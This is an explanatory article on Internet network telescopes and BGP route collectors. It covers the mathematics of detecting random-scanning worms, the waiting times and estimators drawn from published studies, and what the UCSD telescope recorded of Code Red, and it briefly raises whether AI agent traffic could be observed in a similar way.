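# Internet-wide observatories for fast worms and routing failures, and whether AI agent traffic could be watched the same way

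## Addresses, routes and the two kinds of observatory

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that agree to carry one another's traffic. Each operator can watch only the traffic that crosses its own equipment. A worm that reaches most of the world in an afternoon, or a mistake in one country that makes websites unreachable in another, can therefore look like a local fault to everyone it affects. To see beyond individual networks, researchers and operators have built two kinds of shared instrument. Network telescopes record the packets that arrive at unused addresses, and route collectors record the messages that networks exchange about which addresses they can reach.

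AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as calling tools or messaging other agents, now produce their own traffic. It is an open question whether a shared instrument could monitor that traffic in the same way, and answering it requires some knowledge of why the older instruments work.

### Addresses, packets and ports

Any machine that others can reach directly on the Internet has a numerical address. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), an address is 32 bits long, which allows 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, addresses. People write an address as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 10.20.30.40, with each number standing for eight bits.

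Operators handle addresses in blocks called prefixes. All addresses in a prefix share their first n bits, and the prefix is written as its first address followed by /n. For example, 10.20.0.0/16 runs from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255. A larger n means a smaller block.

| Prefix length | Addresses in the block | Share of all IPv4 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| /8 | 16,777,216 | 1 in 256 |
| /16 | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |
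| /24 | 256 | 1 in about 16.8 million |
| /32 | 1 | 1 in about 4.3 billion |

The right-hand column is also a probability. A program that picks IPv4 addresses at random will land in any given /8 about once in 256 tries. *Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) bases its whole account of what such an instrument can measure on the fact that a random target falls inside a monitored /x with probability 1/2^x. The newer IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, so a random guess there almost never hits anything.

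Data travels in packets. Each packet has a header containing its source and destination addresses, but the sender fills in both and can write a false source. The header of most packets also contains a port number between 0 and 65,535, which identifies the program on the receiving machine that should get the contents. Web servers usually listen on ports 80 and 443. Someone looking for a way in often tries one port across many addresses, or many ports on a single address. Both are forms of scanning.

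Most traffic uses one of two sets of rules on top of this. Under TCP (the Transmission Control Protocol), the sender requests a connection, waits for a reply, confirms it, and normally sends data only after that. Under UDP (the User Datagram Protocol), the sender can put data in the first packet and needs no reply. An instrument that never answers therefore usually receives only the opening request over TCP, so it can record that somebody tried a certain port but not what they meant to deliver. Over UDP it may receive the entire message. A program attacking over TCP also needs an answer from a machine before it can deliver anything, while one using UDP can send complete attacks as fast as its connection allows.

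In a week of December 2009, TCP requests made up most of the traffic that the telescope at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) received at unused addresses. Nearly all of these requests were aimed at port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. Both findings come from *A Real-time Lens into Dark Address Space of the Internet*, a funding proposal from CAIDA, the measurement group that runs the telescope.

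### How a route travels

An autonomous system (AS) is a network, or a group of networks under one operator, with its own number and its own policy about whose traffic it will carry. A university, a telephone company or a cloud provider can be an AS. Autonomous systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which prefixes they can reach.

Take three invented networks: a university A, its provider B, and a distant provider C that connects to B. The university holds 10.20.0.0/16. (Real addresses that begin with 10 work only inside private networks, so the example does no harm.)

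1. A announces to B that it can reach 10.20.0.0/16, with the path "A".
2. B stores the route, puts its own number in front, and announces it to C with the path "B, A".
3. C stores the route. From then on it hands packets for those addresses to B, and B hands them to A.

The announcement travels from A through B to C, and traffic flows in the opposite direction. If the line between A and B fails, B withdraws the route, and C has to find another path or drop the packets. In these steps, B accepts A's announcement and C accepts B's without proof that A holds the addresses.

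A router at C holds many such routes. The largest IPv4 tables that reach RouteViews, the University of Oregon's route-collecting project, contain about 1.1 million prefixes, according to APNIC's *All the new things* (2026). Some of those prefixes overlap. Suppose the hospital at the example university, which uses 10.20.30.0/24, buys a second connection from a provider D, and D announces the /24. C's router now has two matching entries for a packet to 10.20.30.40, the university's /16 through B and the hospital's /24 through D, and it will use the /24.

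Routers prefer the narrower prefix so that operators can make exceptions. The university's /16 covers 65,536 addresses, and the hospital's /24 covers 256 of them. Without the rule, the university would have to replace its single announcement with eight smaller ones that cover everything except the hospital, and every router in the world would have to store all eight. Routers compare prefix length before anything else, so they choose a /24 with a long path over a /16 with a short one, even if the network that announced the /24 had no authority to do so.

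### Leaks and hijacks

Which routes a network announces depends largely on who pays whom. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the Internet. Two networks of similar standing may instead connect as peers. Peers normally announce to each other only the routes to their own customers, because neither operator wants to carry traffic between third parties. Each operator has to implement these business agreements with filters on its own routers.

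A route leak happens when a filter fails. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines it as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope". Imagine a furniture maker that buys connections from two providers, North and South, which are peers of each other. North announces to the furniture maker a route to the university's addresses, 10.20.0.0/16. A technician at the furniture maker deletes a line from a filter, and the company's router passes the route on to South. South already had a good path to those addresses through North, but it ranks routes from customers above routes from peers, so it switches to the furniture maker's route and announces it to its neighbours. Packets for the university now cross a connection bought for an office, where they may be delayed, or dropped if it fills up.

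Sriram and colleagues compare this common form of leak to a hairpin turn. In one real case they describe, Telekom Malaysia leaked about 179,000 prefixes to the carrier Level 3, which accepted them and spread them further. The researchers attribute most leaks to accidental misconfiguration, though a leak can be deliberate. Both kinds may expose traffic to eavesdropping along the wrong path.

A hijack is a BGP announcement that claims addresses, or a path to them, without the right to do so. Suppose a small hosting company with no connection to the university announces 10.20.30.0/24 while the only legitimate route is the university's /16. Every router that accepts the new announcement will send the hospital's traffic to the hosting company. The university's announcement is still in place, and its routers show nothing wrong. Its staff might learn of the problem only from a patient who cannot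 load the website, or from someone who can see other networks' routing tables.

The distinction between leaks and hijacks is not always clear. Sriram and colleagues count it as a leak when a network learns a prefix from one provider and announces it to another as if the prefix were its own. They give the China Telecom incident of April 2010 as an example, and one of the articles they cite for it has "Hijack" in its title. An archive of BGP messages can show which network claimed which prefix and when, but not whether the claim was malicious or accidental.

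### How a worm finds its victims

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It has to find computers with the flaw it exploits. The crudest way is to generate a random 32-bit number, treat it as an address, send a probe there, and repeat.

Nearly all of these probes miss. If 100,000 machines on the Internet have the flaw, about one probe in 43,000 finds one of them. An infected machine that sends 10 probes a second therefore needs 72 minutes, on average, to find its first victim. Each victim then starts probing too, so the number of infected machines grows exponentially until vulnerable ones become scarce. How fast it grows depends on the scan rate, the number of addresses an infected machine probes per second. At 4,000 probes a second, the average time to find a first victim falls to 11 seconds.

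A worm that picks addresses at random probes empty blocks as readily as full ones, so an observer can detect it by monitoring unused addresses. Ideally, a telescope that covers a whole /8 receives about one in every 256 probes from every infected machine. However, CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* warns that many worms do not scan truly at random, and that network problems, some caused by the worm itself, can stop probes from getting through.

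### What each instrument records

The name "telescope" comes from comparing packets arriving in a block of addresses to photons entering the aperture of an optical telescope. A larger aperture collects more photons and shows finer spatial detail. Moore and colleagues point out that a larger block of addresses instead improves precision in time, so the observer can say more exactly when an event began and ended.

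CAIDA's *STARDUST*, a proposal for work that began in 2017, describes how a UCSD router announced the telescope's address block by BGP like any other prefix, so that the rest of the Internet sent traffic for those addresses to UCSD. A switch copied all the incoming traffic, and a server then discarded the packets for the few addresses that had real users and saved the rest. No machines use the remaining addresses, so packets sent to them get no reply.

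Researchers call the traffic that arrives at a telescope background radiation. It includes scans, worm probes and errors, such as packets sent to a mistyped address. It also includes replies to packets the telescope never sent. An attacker may try to overwhelm a website by flooding it with packets that carry random false source addresses. The website tries to answer them all, and some of the answers go to addresses inside the telescope. Researchers can use these replies to work out who is under attack, and roughly how heavily, without access to the victim's network.

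Network telescopes do not answer senders, and CAIDA's *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)* acknowledges that this lack of interaction makes it hard for researchers to establish a sender's intent. A honeypot, a decoy system that answers those who contact it and records what they do, can draw out the sender's next step.

A route collector, by contrast, holds ordinary BGP sessions with routers in volunteer networks and archives each announcement and withdrawal they send. It announces no routes back. Smith (2026), in *The RouteViews Project*, tells prospective volunteers that the project will send them no prefixes and asks them not to request any. Since a network sends packets only where it has a route, no user's traffic passes through the collector. In the hospital example, a collector could record the hosting company's false /24 announcement, with its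 time and path, but none of the patients' messages. A telescope elsewhere would probably record nothing of the incident.

The telescope still depends on the routing system. If another network announces part of the telescope's address block, that network receives the background radiation sent to that part. CAIDA found prefixes in this condition in January 2025. Radio amateurs had borrowed the addresses from the block and kept announcing them after their loans expired.

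The telescope's address block belonged to the amateur radio community, which received the /8 in 1981 for experiments linking radio equipment to the Internet and never filled it. UCSD had carried the block's traffic since the 1990s, so the stray packets were already reaching the campus. The telescope has operated since 2001, although according to CAIDA slides its continuous archive begins only in the summer of 2003. Männel, Mücke and colleagues (2025) call it the largest and longest-running telescope that supports scientific research in *Lessons Learned from Operating a Large Network Telescope*.

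RouteViews is older. The University of Oregon started it in 1995, with a single router in its computing centre, because network operators wanted to see how their own announcements looked from outside. It began archiving the raw data in 1997, according to CAIDA's *RouteViews*, and researchers came to use what had started as a tool for finding faults.

The founders of both projects could rely on how the Internet already worked. Anyone can send a packet to any address in IPv4's single numbered space, and a stranger cannot tell in advance which addresses are empty, so an unused block receives a sample of the activity everywhere else. Networks must describe their routes to their neighbours in a common format to receive traffic, so a volunteer gives a collector little that it does not already share with other networks. AI agents, however, might find each other by name instead of by guessing addresses,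 and communicate over encrypted connections or entirely inside one company's service. The question is which features of the Internet made the telescope and the collector possible, and whether agent traffic has those features or workable substitutes.

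## How unused addresses measure a spreading worm

Moore and colleagues used p, the chance that a single random probe lands in the monitored block, to analyze first one infected machine and then a whole epidemic.

### One infected machine

Take a machine that probes r random addresses a second. Each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p. In T seconds the machine sends rT probes, and if it chooses each address independently of the others, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^(rT). So the chance that the telescope has received at least one packet is

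1 − (1 − p)^(rT)

If an infected machine sends r probes a second to random addresses, and each probe has probability p of hitting the monitored block, the first hit takes 1/p probes on average, or 1/(rp) seconds. Code Red, a worm of July 2001, sent roughly 10 probes a second from each infected machine. At that rate, a machine would first hit a monitored /8, where p is 1/256, after 25.6 seconds on average.

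The average hides a wide spread. The packet has a 63.2% chance of arriving within those 25.6 seconds, and an operator who wants to be 99.999% sure of receiving one has to wait 4.9 minutes. For any level of certainty P, the time needed is ln(1 − P) / (r ln(1 − p)). Moore and colleagues give these waits for a sender that makes 10 probes a second:

| Telescope | Median wait | Mean wait | Wait for 95% certainty |
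|---|---|---|---|
| /8 | 17.7 seconds | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| /14 | 18.9 minutes | 27.3 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| /16 | 1.26 hours | 1.82 hours | 5.5 hours |
| /19 | 10.1 hours | 14.6 hours | 1.8 days |
| /24 | 13.5 days | 19.4 days | 58.2 days |

A single unused address would receive its first packet after more than 13 years. The largest telescopes can also miss short events. If a machine probes only ten addresses and stops, even a /8 has less than a 4% chance of recording any of the probes.

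A machine may also have been scanning for some time before its first packet reaches the telescope. With a /8 telescope, the operator can be 99% confident that a machine sending 10 probes a second started no more than two minutes before that packet. The same margin applies to how long it kept scanning after its last packet.

Gaps in the middle of a scan cause a different error, in which one event is counted as several. An analyst has to choose how long a gap must be before the packets on either side count as separate events. An earlier study of flooding attacks used five minutes on a /8. Moore and colleagues calculate that with this setting, chance alone would be expected to split a week-long event in two if its rate was between about 0.0008 and 8.4 packets a second. On a /16 the range is 0.1 to 2,150, which includes many real attacks. Machines infected with Code Red sent 5 to 10 probes a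 second, so even a /8 could record one long infection as several.

To estimate how many probes a machine sent, the analyst divides the number of packets received by p. If a /8 receives 300 packets from one machine in ten minutes, the machine sent about 300 × 256 = 76,800 probes, or 128 a second. A count of 300 typically varies by chance by about 17 either way, so the estimate has an error of around 6%. With a count of four, the error would be about 50%.

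### Why one packet is not enough

A lone packet at an unused address may be only a stray error, so analysts usually want k packets from the same source before they call it an event. If a source sends n packets to random addresses, the chance that at least k of them reach the telescope is

1 − Σ C(n, y) p^y (1 − p)^(n − y), summed from y = 0 to k − 1

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y packets out of n. Moore and colleagues apply this to the victim of a flooding attack that sends 500 replies a second to forged addresses for one minute. (One line of their published calculation prints the rate as 1,000, but the 30,000 packets they use are 500 a second.) A /8 has a 95.2% chance of receiving at least 100 of the packets. A /16 has a 36.7% chance of receiving even one, and if the attack goes on for five minutes the figure rises only to 89.9%. Nobody could work out the size of an attack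 from one or two packets anyway.

*The Age of DDoScovery* (2024), a comparison of academic and industry data on flooding attacks, reports that the rule used for the UCSD telescope requires at least 25 packets and a duration of at least 60 seconds. Zeek, a widely used intrusion-detection program, also has a default threshold of 25, labeling a source a scanner once it has tried that many different addresses on one port within five minutes.

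The right k depends heavily on the size of the telescope, and researchers have not always adjusted it. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, compared the UCSD telescope with one they built from 336 rented cloud addresses. In 15 minutes, a scanner sending 100,000 packets a second across the whole Internet should deliver about 226,430 packets to the UCSD telescope and 7.04 to the cloud one. A threshold of 25 addresses would therefore miss it in the cloud. They instead tried thresholds from 2 to 100 addresses on each telescope and looked for the point beyond which a stricter threshold removed few further sources. They then checked how many of the remaining sources appeared on public lists of known scanners and abusive addresses. As they concede, those lists favour machines noisy enough for someone to have reported them.

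### A growing population of infected machines

A worm adds senders as it spreads. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines on the Internet. A random probe reaches one of them with probability N/2^32, so at the beginning each infected machine causes new infections at a rate of

β = rN / 2^32

per second, which epidemiologists call the contact rate. The number of infected machines at time t follows the logistic curve

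I(t) = N e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T now stands for the moment at which half of the vulnerable machines have the worm. The curve begins as almost pure exponential growth with a doubling time of (ln 2)/β. It is steepest at T and flattens as the worm runs out of victims. Public-health researchers use the same model for diseases that spread by random contact, and it leaves out recovery: a machine, once infected, scans forever.

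Growth changes the waiting times a great deal. The following example is arithmetic from the model, with no measurements in it. A worm starts from one machine, every infected machine scans 4,000 addresses a second (the average for Slammer, the worm of January 2003), and the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds. After t seconds they have together sent

4,000 × (8.5 / ln 2) × (2^(t/8.5) − 1)

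probes. Multiplying by p gives the expected number of hits on a telescope. That number reaches one after about 10 seconds on a /16. On a /24 it takes about 72 seconds, when some 340 machines carry the worm. If the original machine were scanning alone, the mean wait on the /24 would be 70 minutes.

A telescope 256 times smaller takes 256 times longer to detect a single steady sender, but the /24 detects this worm only about a minute later. A packet from any infected machine is enough, and there are soon hundreds of them. Requiring 25 packets instead of one delays detection on the /24 from 72 seconds to about 111. In those 39 seconds, the number of infected machines grows from 340 to about 8,500, roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines implied by these growth figures.

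### Counting packets and counting machines

A telescope provides running totals of the packets that arrive and the distinct addresses that send them. Packet counts are steadier because they add up the probes of all infected machines, so missing some machines entirely makes little difference. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red and fitted the logistic model to what telescopes of different sizes would have recorded. Packet counts gave good fits for telescopes as small as a /24, while host counts gave good fits only for a /17 or larger. Early attempts with host counts from real worms went much worse.

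Packet counts have a limitation that no amount of data removes. Between times a and b, the expected number of packets at the telescope is

2^32 × p × ln[(1 + e^(β(b − T))) / (1 + e^(β(a − T)))]

The scan rate r and the population N appear here only as a product, inside β. In the example above, rN is about 350 million probes a second, which could mean 88,000 vulnerable machines each scanning at 4,000 probes a second or 880,000 each scanning at 400. Both worms would produce the same curve of packets at the telescope. After the worm has infected every machine it can, packets arrive at a rate of prN, which again gives only the product. An official therefore cannot tell from packet counts alone how many computers need repair.

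Counting source addresses can separate the two, but the count lags behind the infections. The telescope records a newly infected machine only when one of the machine's probes lands there. This takes 1/(rp) seconds on average, where r is the machine's probes per second and p is the fraction of all addresses the telescope covers. Machines that Slammer infected behind 56-kilobit modems could send about 17 probes a second, so a /16 would record only 61% of them in an hour of continuous scanning. It would record fewer than 43% of Code Red's machines in the same time.

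The same equations imply that, during the exponential phase, a telescope of M addresses will have recorded a fraction M/(M + N) of the machines infected so far, where N is the number of vulnerable machines. If N is 360,000, about as many as Code Red infected, the fraction is 98% for a /8 and 15% for a /16. It doesn't depend on the worm's speed, because faster probing shortens the delay in recording a machine and the doubling time in the same proportion. In the simulation by Moore and colleagues, the host count from a /8 overlaps the true infection curve, while the count from a /16 lags behind it and loses the logistic shape.

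Analysts also have to choose between counting the addresses active in each interval and keeping a cumulative total. A cumulative total eventually includes slow scanners, but it also keeps counting machines after they are repaired, and it counts a machine twice if its provider gives it a new address.

### Correcting the host count

Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, found a way to undo the delay. Suppose each infected machine sends η probes in one monitoring interval, say a minute. A machine that the telescope has not yet recorded then has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)^η of turning up during the next minute. If the analyst knows that chance and counts how many new addresses do turn up, the number still hidden follows by division. Written out, with C_t for the cumulative number of machines recorded by time t, the estimate of the true number infected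 is

Î_t = (C_(t+1) − (1 − p)^η C_t) / (1 − (1 − p)^η)

In one of their simulations, the telescope monitors 131,072 addresses and each infected machine sends 358 probes a minute. At those settings, the telescope has about a 1.09% chance of detecting any given unrecorded machine in a minute. To use invented counts, if it has recorded 1,000 machines and detects 30 new ones in the next minute, those 30 are about 1.09% of the machines that were still hidden. That implies about 2,760 hidden machines and 3,760 infected machines in all. The calculation needs data from only one interval after the moment it describes, so analysts can run it while the worm is still spreading.

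In the simulation, the corrected figure stayed close to the true number of infections until the last phase of the outbreak. It then drifted from the true number because Zou and colleagues had given the machines different scan rates, and the infected machines not yet detected were mostly slow. The drift disappeared when every machine scanned at the same rate.

But the correction also makes the estimate noisier, because it divides by a very small number and so magnifies random errors in the count. The variance formula that Zou and colleagues derive implies that an error of one machine in the recorded count becomes a typical error of about 130 machines in the estimate. With a telescope of 16,384 addresses, it becomes about 1,000, and the corrected curve for that size in their simulation was very noisy.

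The formula also requires η, which a telescope cannot measure directly because it receives only a small fraction of the probes any one machine sends. Zou and colleagues wanted to measure it with a second kind of monitor, at the exit of an ordinary network, that would record nearly all the probes an infected machine inside sends out. That works if all infected machines scan at similar speeds, but Slammer's machines scanned as fast as their connections allowed, with some reaching 26,000 probes a second. A follow-up paper, *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005), advises caution in applying the correction to such worms. Moore and colleagues add that machines drop out during a real outbreak, whereas the estimator counts them as infected indefinitely, but they still judged that the estimator's advantages outweigh these problems.

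### From counts to an alarm

All of this helps an analyst who already knows that a worm is loose. The simplest way to detect one is to record how many packets arrive for each port on ordinary days and set off an alarm when the count rises well above that level. But the alarm can also go off when there is no worm. One person with a fast scanning tool can push a port far above its usual level, and anyone who knows where the telescope is can trigger the alarm on purpose. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but gives a real worm more time to spread before the alarm goes off.

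Zou and colleagues proposed in 2003 to look at how the traffic grows instead of how much there is. A spreading worm should multiply by nearly the same factor in each interval, at least until it begins to run short of victims or to clog the network. Suppose a port receives 100 probes in one minute, then 103, 106 and 109. Growth of about 3% a minute, minute after minute, is what a worm would produce. A port that goes from 100 to 400 and stays there has probably attracted a new scanner. Their proposed warning centre would work like this:

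1. Monitors around the Internet report the number of probes to each port once per interval.
2. If the count for a port stays above its threshold for three intervals in a row, a Kalman filter starts. This is a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, and it revises the estimate a little with each new one.
3. The filter estimates the infection rate α, the average number of new victims per infected machine per interval.
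4. If α settles at a steady positive value, the centre declares a worm. If α never settles, or hovers around zero, the centre puts the surge down to noise.

The threshold can be fairly low, because crossing it only starts a calculation. In the simulations it was twice the average background level. Once the filter has estimated α and monitors at network exits have provided η, the vulnerable population is N = 2^32 α/η. This separates r from N while most vulnerable machines are still uninfected.

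Zou and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated worms with telescopes covering about a million addresses (a /12). Their version of Code Red had 360,000 vulnerable machines and started from ten infected ones. In the run they describe, traffic crossed the threshold after 126 minutes and the filter started at 128. The worm had infected 1% of the vulnerable machines at 199 minutes and 2% at 223. Between those times, the estimate of α became steady enough to raise an alarm, although it was still rough. A hundred runs with different random numbers gave similar results.

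The 2005 follow-up used the logarithm of the traffic, which turns exponential growth into a straight line and makes the noise shrink as the worm spreads. With that change, the filter detected the simulated Code Red after 157 minutes, when the worm had infected 0.3% of the computers it could infect.

Zou and colleagues reported detecting the simulated Slammer at about 1% infection, much the same as for Code Red, but the warning would leave defenders far less time to act. By calculation from their settings, Code Red would take a little over two hours to spread from 2% of the vulnerable machines to half of them, while Slammer would take about 49 seconds to spread from 1% to half. Zou and colleagues accept that nobody could respond by hand in that time, so the defence would have to be automatic. A false alarm would then do real damage, because a machine would start blocking traffic in response.

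The simulations cannot be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, because every one of them contains a worm. For the background noise, the researchers scaled up hourly counts that one observer published for a single /16 in 2001 and modelled them as a bell curve. They call the scaling very rough, and they reused Code Red's background data for Slammer because they had none for it. Smooth noise of this kind rarely looks like growth. The method also depends on the assumption that only worms make scanning traffic grow exponentially, which they consider reasonable. They suggest further rules to tell a worm from a flooding attack, such as checking whether the traffic has a few specific targets.

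The operator has to choose the monitoring interval before knowing how fast the worm spreads. The simulations used one minute for Code Red and one second for Slammer. A detector with one-minute intervals would have had perhaps three or four data points before Slammer finished spreading. Zou and colleagues suggest recording each probe's arrival time and running several filters in parallel, each with a different interval.

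### Automatic detection in recent telescope data

Researchers now look for a wider range of events in far more traffic. *DarkSim* (Gao, Mok and colleagues, 2024) reports that the daily volume recorded by the UCSD telescope has grown more than a thousandfold in about two decades, to a median of over 3.5 terabytes. The paper's detector uses counts per minute, such as the number of distinct senders on each port, instead of reading the packets. These counts take up roughly a gigabyte a day.

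DarkSim compares traffic patterns without a model of worm growth. It cuts each series of counts into segments of equal length, from five minutes to a day, and rescales them so that busy and quiet ports can be compared. It then measures how closely the shapes of two segments match using dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve along the time axis to fit another. Two scans that follow the same pattern a few minutes apart can therefore still count as similar. A segment that resembles no other may be a one-off event. If a dozen ports suddenly take on the same shape, somebody is probably scanning all of them together.

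The researchers compared DarkSim with DarkGLASSO, an earlier method based on statistical correlations, on a month of data from 128 ports. They inspected plots of the pairs of segments that each method ranked highest. All 120 of DarkSim's pairs shared a visible pattern, compared with at most 73.3% of DarkGLASSO's, depending on the settings. With a looser cut-off, DarkSim also detected as many as 91% of DarkGLASSO's confirmed detections, while DarkGLASSO detected at most 37.5% of DarkSim's. DarkGLASSO missed a half-hour outage that disconnected nearly 2,000 autonomous systems. The events DarkSim missed were mostly brief drops in the number of senders, obscured by noise.

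That is a good result, but narrower than the researchers' phrase "perfect precision" might suggest. They judged their own method's output, and only its most confident detections. They had no complete list of events in June 2023, so they could not say how many both methods missed. A person also still has to find the explanation for a shared pattern.

DarkSim's best demonstration concerns 14 ports used by products that Microsoft patched on 14 February 2023. Nine days later, 12 of those ports began to show the same unusual pattern of senders. Gao and colleagues then searched a year and a half of data for that pattern and found matches on more than 1,600 other ports. They used day-long segments and processed stored data in batches, so the method is much better suited to investigating last month's scanning than to warning of a worm that doubles in seconds.

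*DarkBench*, a set of slides by Gao, Mok and colleagues, describes a common test for automatic detectors, which should make them easier to compare. The test uses three sets of UCSD recordings, from 2016, 2023 and 2025. Labels come from the recognisable packets that certain tools and malware send, and from the addresses of companies that scan openly. The results are still preliminary. A detector could also score well on familiar scanning tools but do badly on something new, which matters most for early warning. CAIDA plans a library of labelled recordings of real outbreaks and scans, also for comparing detectors.

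### Spreading the telescope out

An operator who cannot get a larger block can use several small ones together. If a worm picks addresses uniformly at random, sixteen separate /16s receive the same share of its probes as one /12, and every formula above holds with the combined p. Moore and colleagues list other advantages of such a distributed telescope. Several sites can share the load when traffic peaks, and differences between them can reveal a worm that favours some parts of the address space. But the operators have to synchronise their clocks, combine their data quickly, and allow for sites that some senders cannot reach.

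For worms that do not pick addresses at random, the arrangement of the blocks can matter more than their total size. In their 2005 paper, Zou and colleagues simulated a worm like Blaster, which chooses a starting address and works upwards one address at a time. Even at Slammer's 4,000 probes a second, one machine would need about 12 days to go through all of IPv4, so most infected machines would not come near any particular large block for days. The simulation compared two telescopes of about a million addresses each. While the worm was spreading, the telescope made of 16 blocks recorded less than 0.1% of the infected machines, and the one made of 1,024 smaller blocks recorded just under 4%.

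That is still a poor count of the victims, but it was enough to raise an alarm. The packet counts from the 1,024 blocks fluctuated because machines kept entering and leaving the monitored ranges. After smoothing, the counts tracked the worm's growth well, and the Kalman filter detected the worm before it had infected 1.3% of the vulnerable population. The 16 blocks sometimes worked as well but often worked badly, depending on where the early victims were.

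Kempen and colleagues spread their telescope much more widely, placing 336 addresses in 143 cloud regions. The deployment costs about $79 a day at 2026 list prices, and it recorded scanners that two conventional telescopes did not. But 336 addresses is only slightly more than the 256 in a /24, and spreading them out does not raise p, the chance that a randomly aimed packet reaches the telescope. The researchers confirm that small distributed telescopes are badly suited to observing random events, such as replies sent by victims of flooding attacks.

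### Uniform targets and complete recordings

The formulas hold only if senders choose each address independently and with equal probability. Moore and colleagues list several ways real programs depart from this. A worm may skip part of the address space, prefer addresses near the machine it is on, or have a faulty random-number generator. Any of these changes the telescope's effective size, and the change often can't be detected from the packets alone. For example, a worm that scans only the half of the address space containing the telescope produces the same counts as one that scans the whole space at twice the speed. Researchers need the worm's code to tell the two apart.

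A worm can also start from a prepared list of vulnerable machines and send nothing to unused addresses until it has finished the list. Zou and colleagues simulated such a worm with a list of 1,000 machines. Their detector still recognised the worm by the time it had infected 1% to 2% of the vulnerable machines, but only because the worm switched to random scanning after finishing the list. Kempen and colleagues cite several recent studies that find scanners have moved away from uniform targeting.

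The formulas also assume that the telescope records every packet sent to its addresses. Moore and colleagues warn that a large event can saturate the links leading to the telescope or overwhelm the machines that store the data, and that routing failures can cut off some senders entirely. In all these cases the analyst will underestimate the scan rate. The losses are likely to be worst when the worm is most active. If packet counts level off, the worm may have run out of victims, or the telescope's connection may be full.

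The UCSD telescope has this problem on quiet days too. Mok and claffy (2026) report in *CANIS* that shifting use of the underlying addresses, rapid traffic growth and routing disruptions are harming the integrity of its data. If a reused prefix drops out of the recording, p falls, and to an analyst who keeps dividing by the old p, a worm will appear to shrink even though it hasn't changed. CAIDA intends to log the state of the network and the recording system alongside the packets, so researchers can check whether a finding rests on a flawed recording.

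## What the telescopes recorded of Code Red and Slammer

Code Red was the first worm that researchers traced across the Internet with a telescope. Within eight days in July 2001, it broke both of the formulas' main assumptions. Its first version did not pick targets at random, and its second, which did, caused so much congestion that UCSD blocked the traffic before it reached the recorder.

### A fixed seed and a random one

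Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web-server software. The security firm eEye published the flaw on 18 June, Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, and the worm appeared on 12 July.

Programs usually generate "random" numbers with a formula that computes each number from the previous one. The starting number is called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Code Red ran 100 threads, or parallel copies of its scanning routine, on each machine, and each thread had a fixed seed. All infected machines therefore scanned the same addresses in the same order. A machine infected on the second day started at the top of lists that others had already worked through, and found mostly machines that were already infected or not vulnerable. New victims added almost nothing to the search, so the worm spread slowly.

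The same mistake made the worm easy to recognise. Moore, Shannon and Brown report in *Code-Red* that infected machines kept probing the same 23 of the UCSD telescope's 16.8 million addresses. They rebuilt the worm's number generator from its disassembled code, and it produced the same 23. All of them came early in the lists, so a newly infected machine would probe the telescope 23 times in its first fifteen minutes. The researchers could use this pattern to separate the worm from ordinary scanning, in which 100 to 600 other machines probed the telescope every two hours.

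The lists also showed that the first three machines to probe the telescope were not among the worm's own targets, so the researchers believe that whoever released the worm had broken into these machines separately and planted it there. The machines seemed to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, China.

At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a second version began to spread. It was almost identical to the first but used a different seed on each machine, so every copy searched its own list of addresses, sending roughly 11 probes a second. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

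### How good the Code Red count is

The figure of 359,000 combines three recordings. Until 16:30 UTC, UCSD saved the header of every packet sent to the telescope's /8. The university then put a filter on a campus router upstream of the recorder to relieve the congestion. After that, the researchers had to rely on sampled traffic summaries from that router and data from two /16s at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

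The filter went in when the worm was near its peak, so nobody knows how long it kept infecting 2,000 machines a minute. The published plot of new infections also shows a spike of 7,700 in one minute, which is an artefact of a gap in the router summaries from 16:51 to 17:21. All the machines infected in that half hour entered the count together when collection resumed.

Moore and Shannon (2001) plotted the three recordings separately in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*. The curve from the full /8 recording rises faster than those from the sampled summaries and the much smaller Berkeley blocks, as the detection formulas predict.

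In the later paper, an address counted as infected only if it sent connection requests to at least two different unused addresses on port 80. This excluded most of the false sources from flooding attacks. The total is still not the number of vulnerable machines, because the worm stopped spreading by design at midnight UTC, when its growth had slowed but not ended. It started again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 addresses that day. Moore and colleagues attribute the lower figure to patching.

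Code Red attacked web servers, but few of its victims looked like working web servers. In the first week of August, only 0.5% of the active addresses had names that marked them as web servers, while 21% had names typical of home broadband or dial-up connections. More than half had no name, so the names give only a partial picture. The daily pattern of activity also suggests that many victims were personal computers. The number of active machines rose sharply around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, as people switched their computers off. The researchers suspect that many were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server.

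The telescope's list of victims also made a survey possible. Each day from 24 July to 28 August, the researchers picked 10,000 of the 359,000 addresses at random, contacted them, and checked whether IIS had the patch. The share of patched machines grew by about 1.5% a day until the end of July, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return. After it did return, the share rose from 32% to 64%. These percentages leave out the many addresses that did not answer. The differences between countries were large:

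| Country | Share of infected addresses, 19 July | Patched by 14 August |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 60% |
| South Korea | 11% | 20% |
| China | 5% | 13% |
| Taiwan | 4% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 66% |

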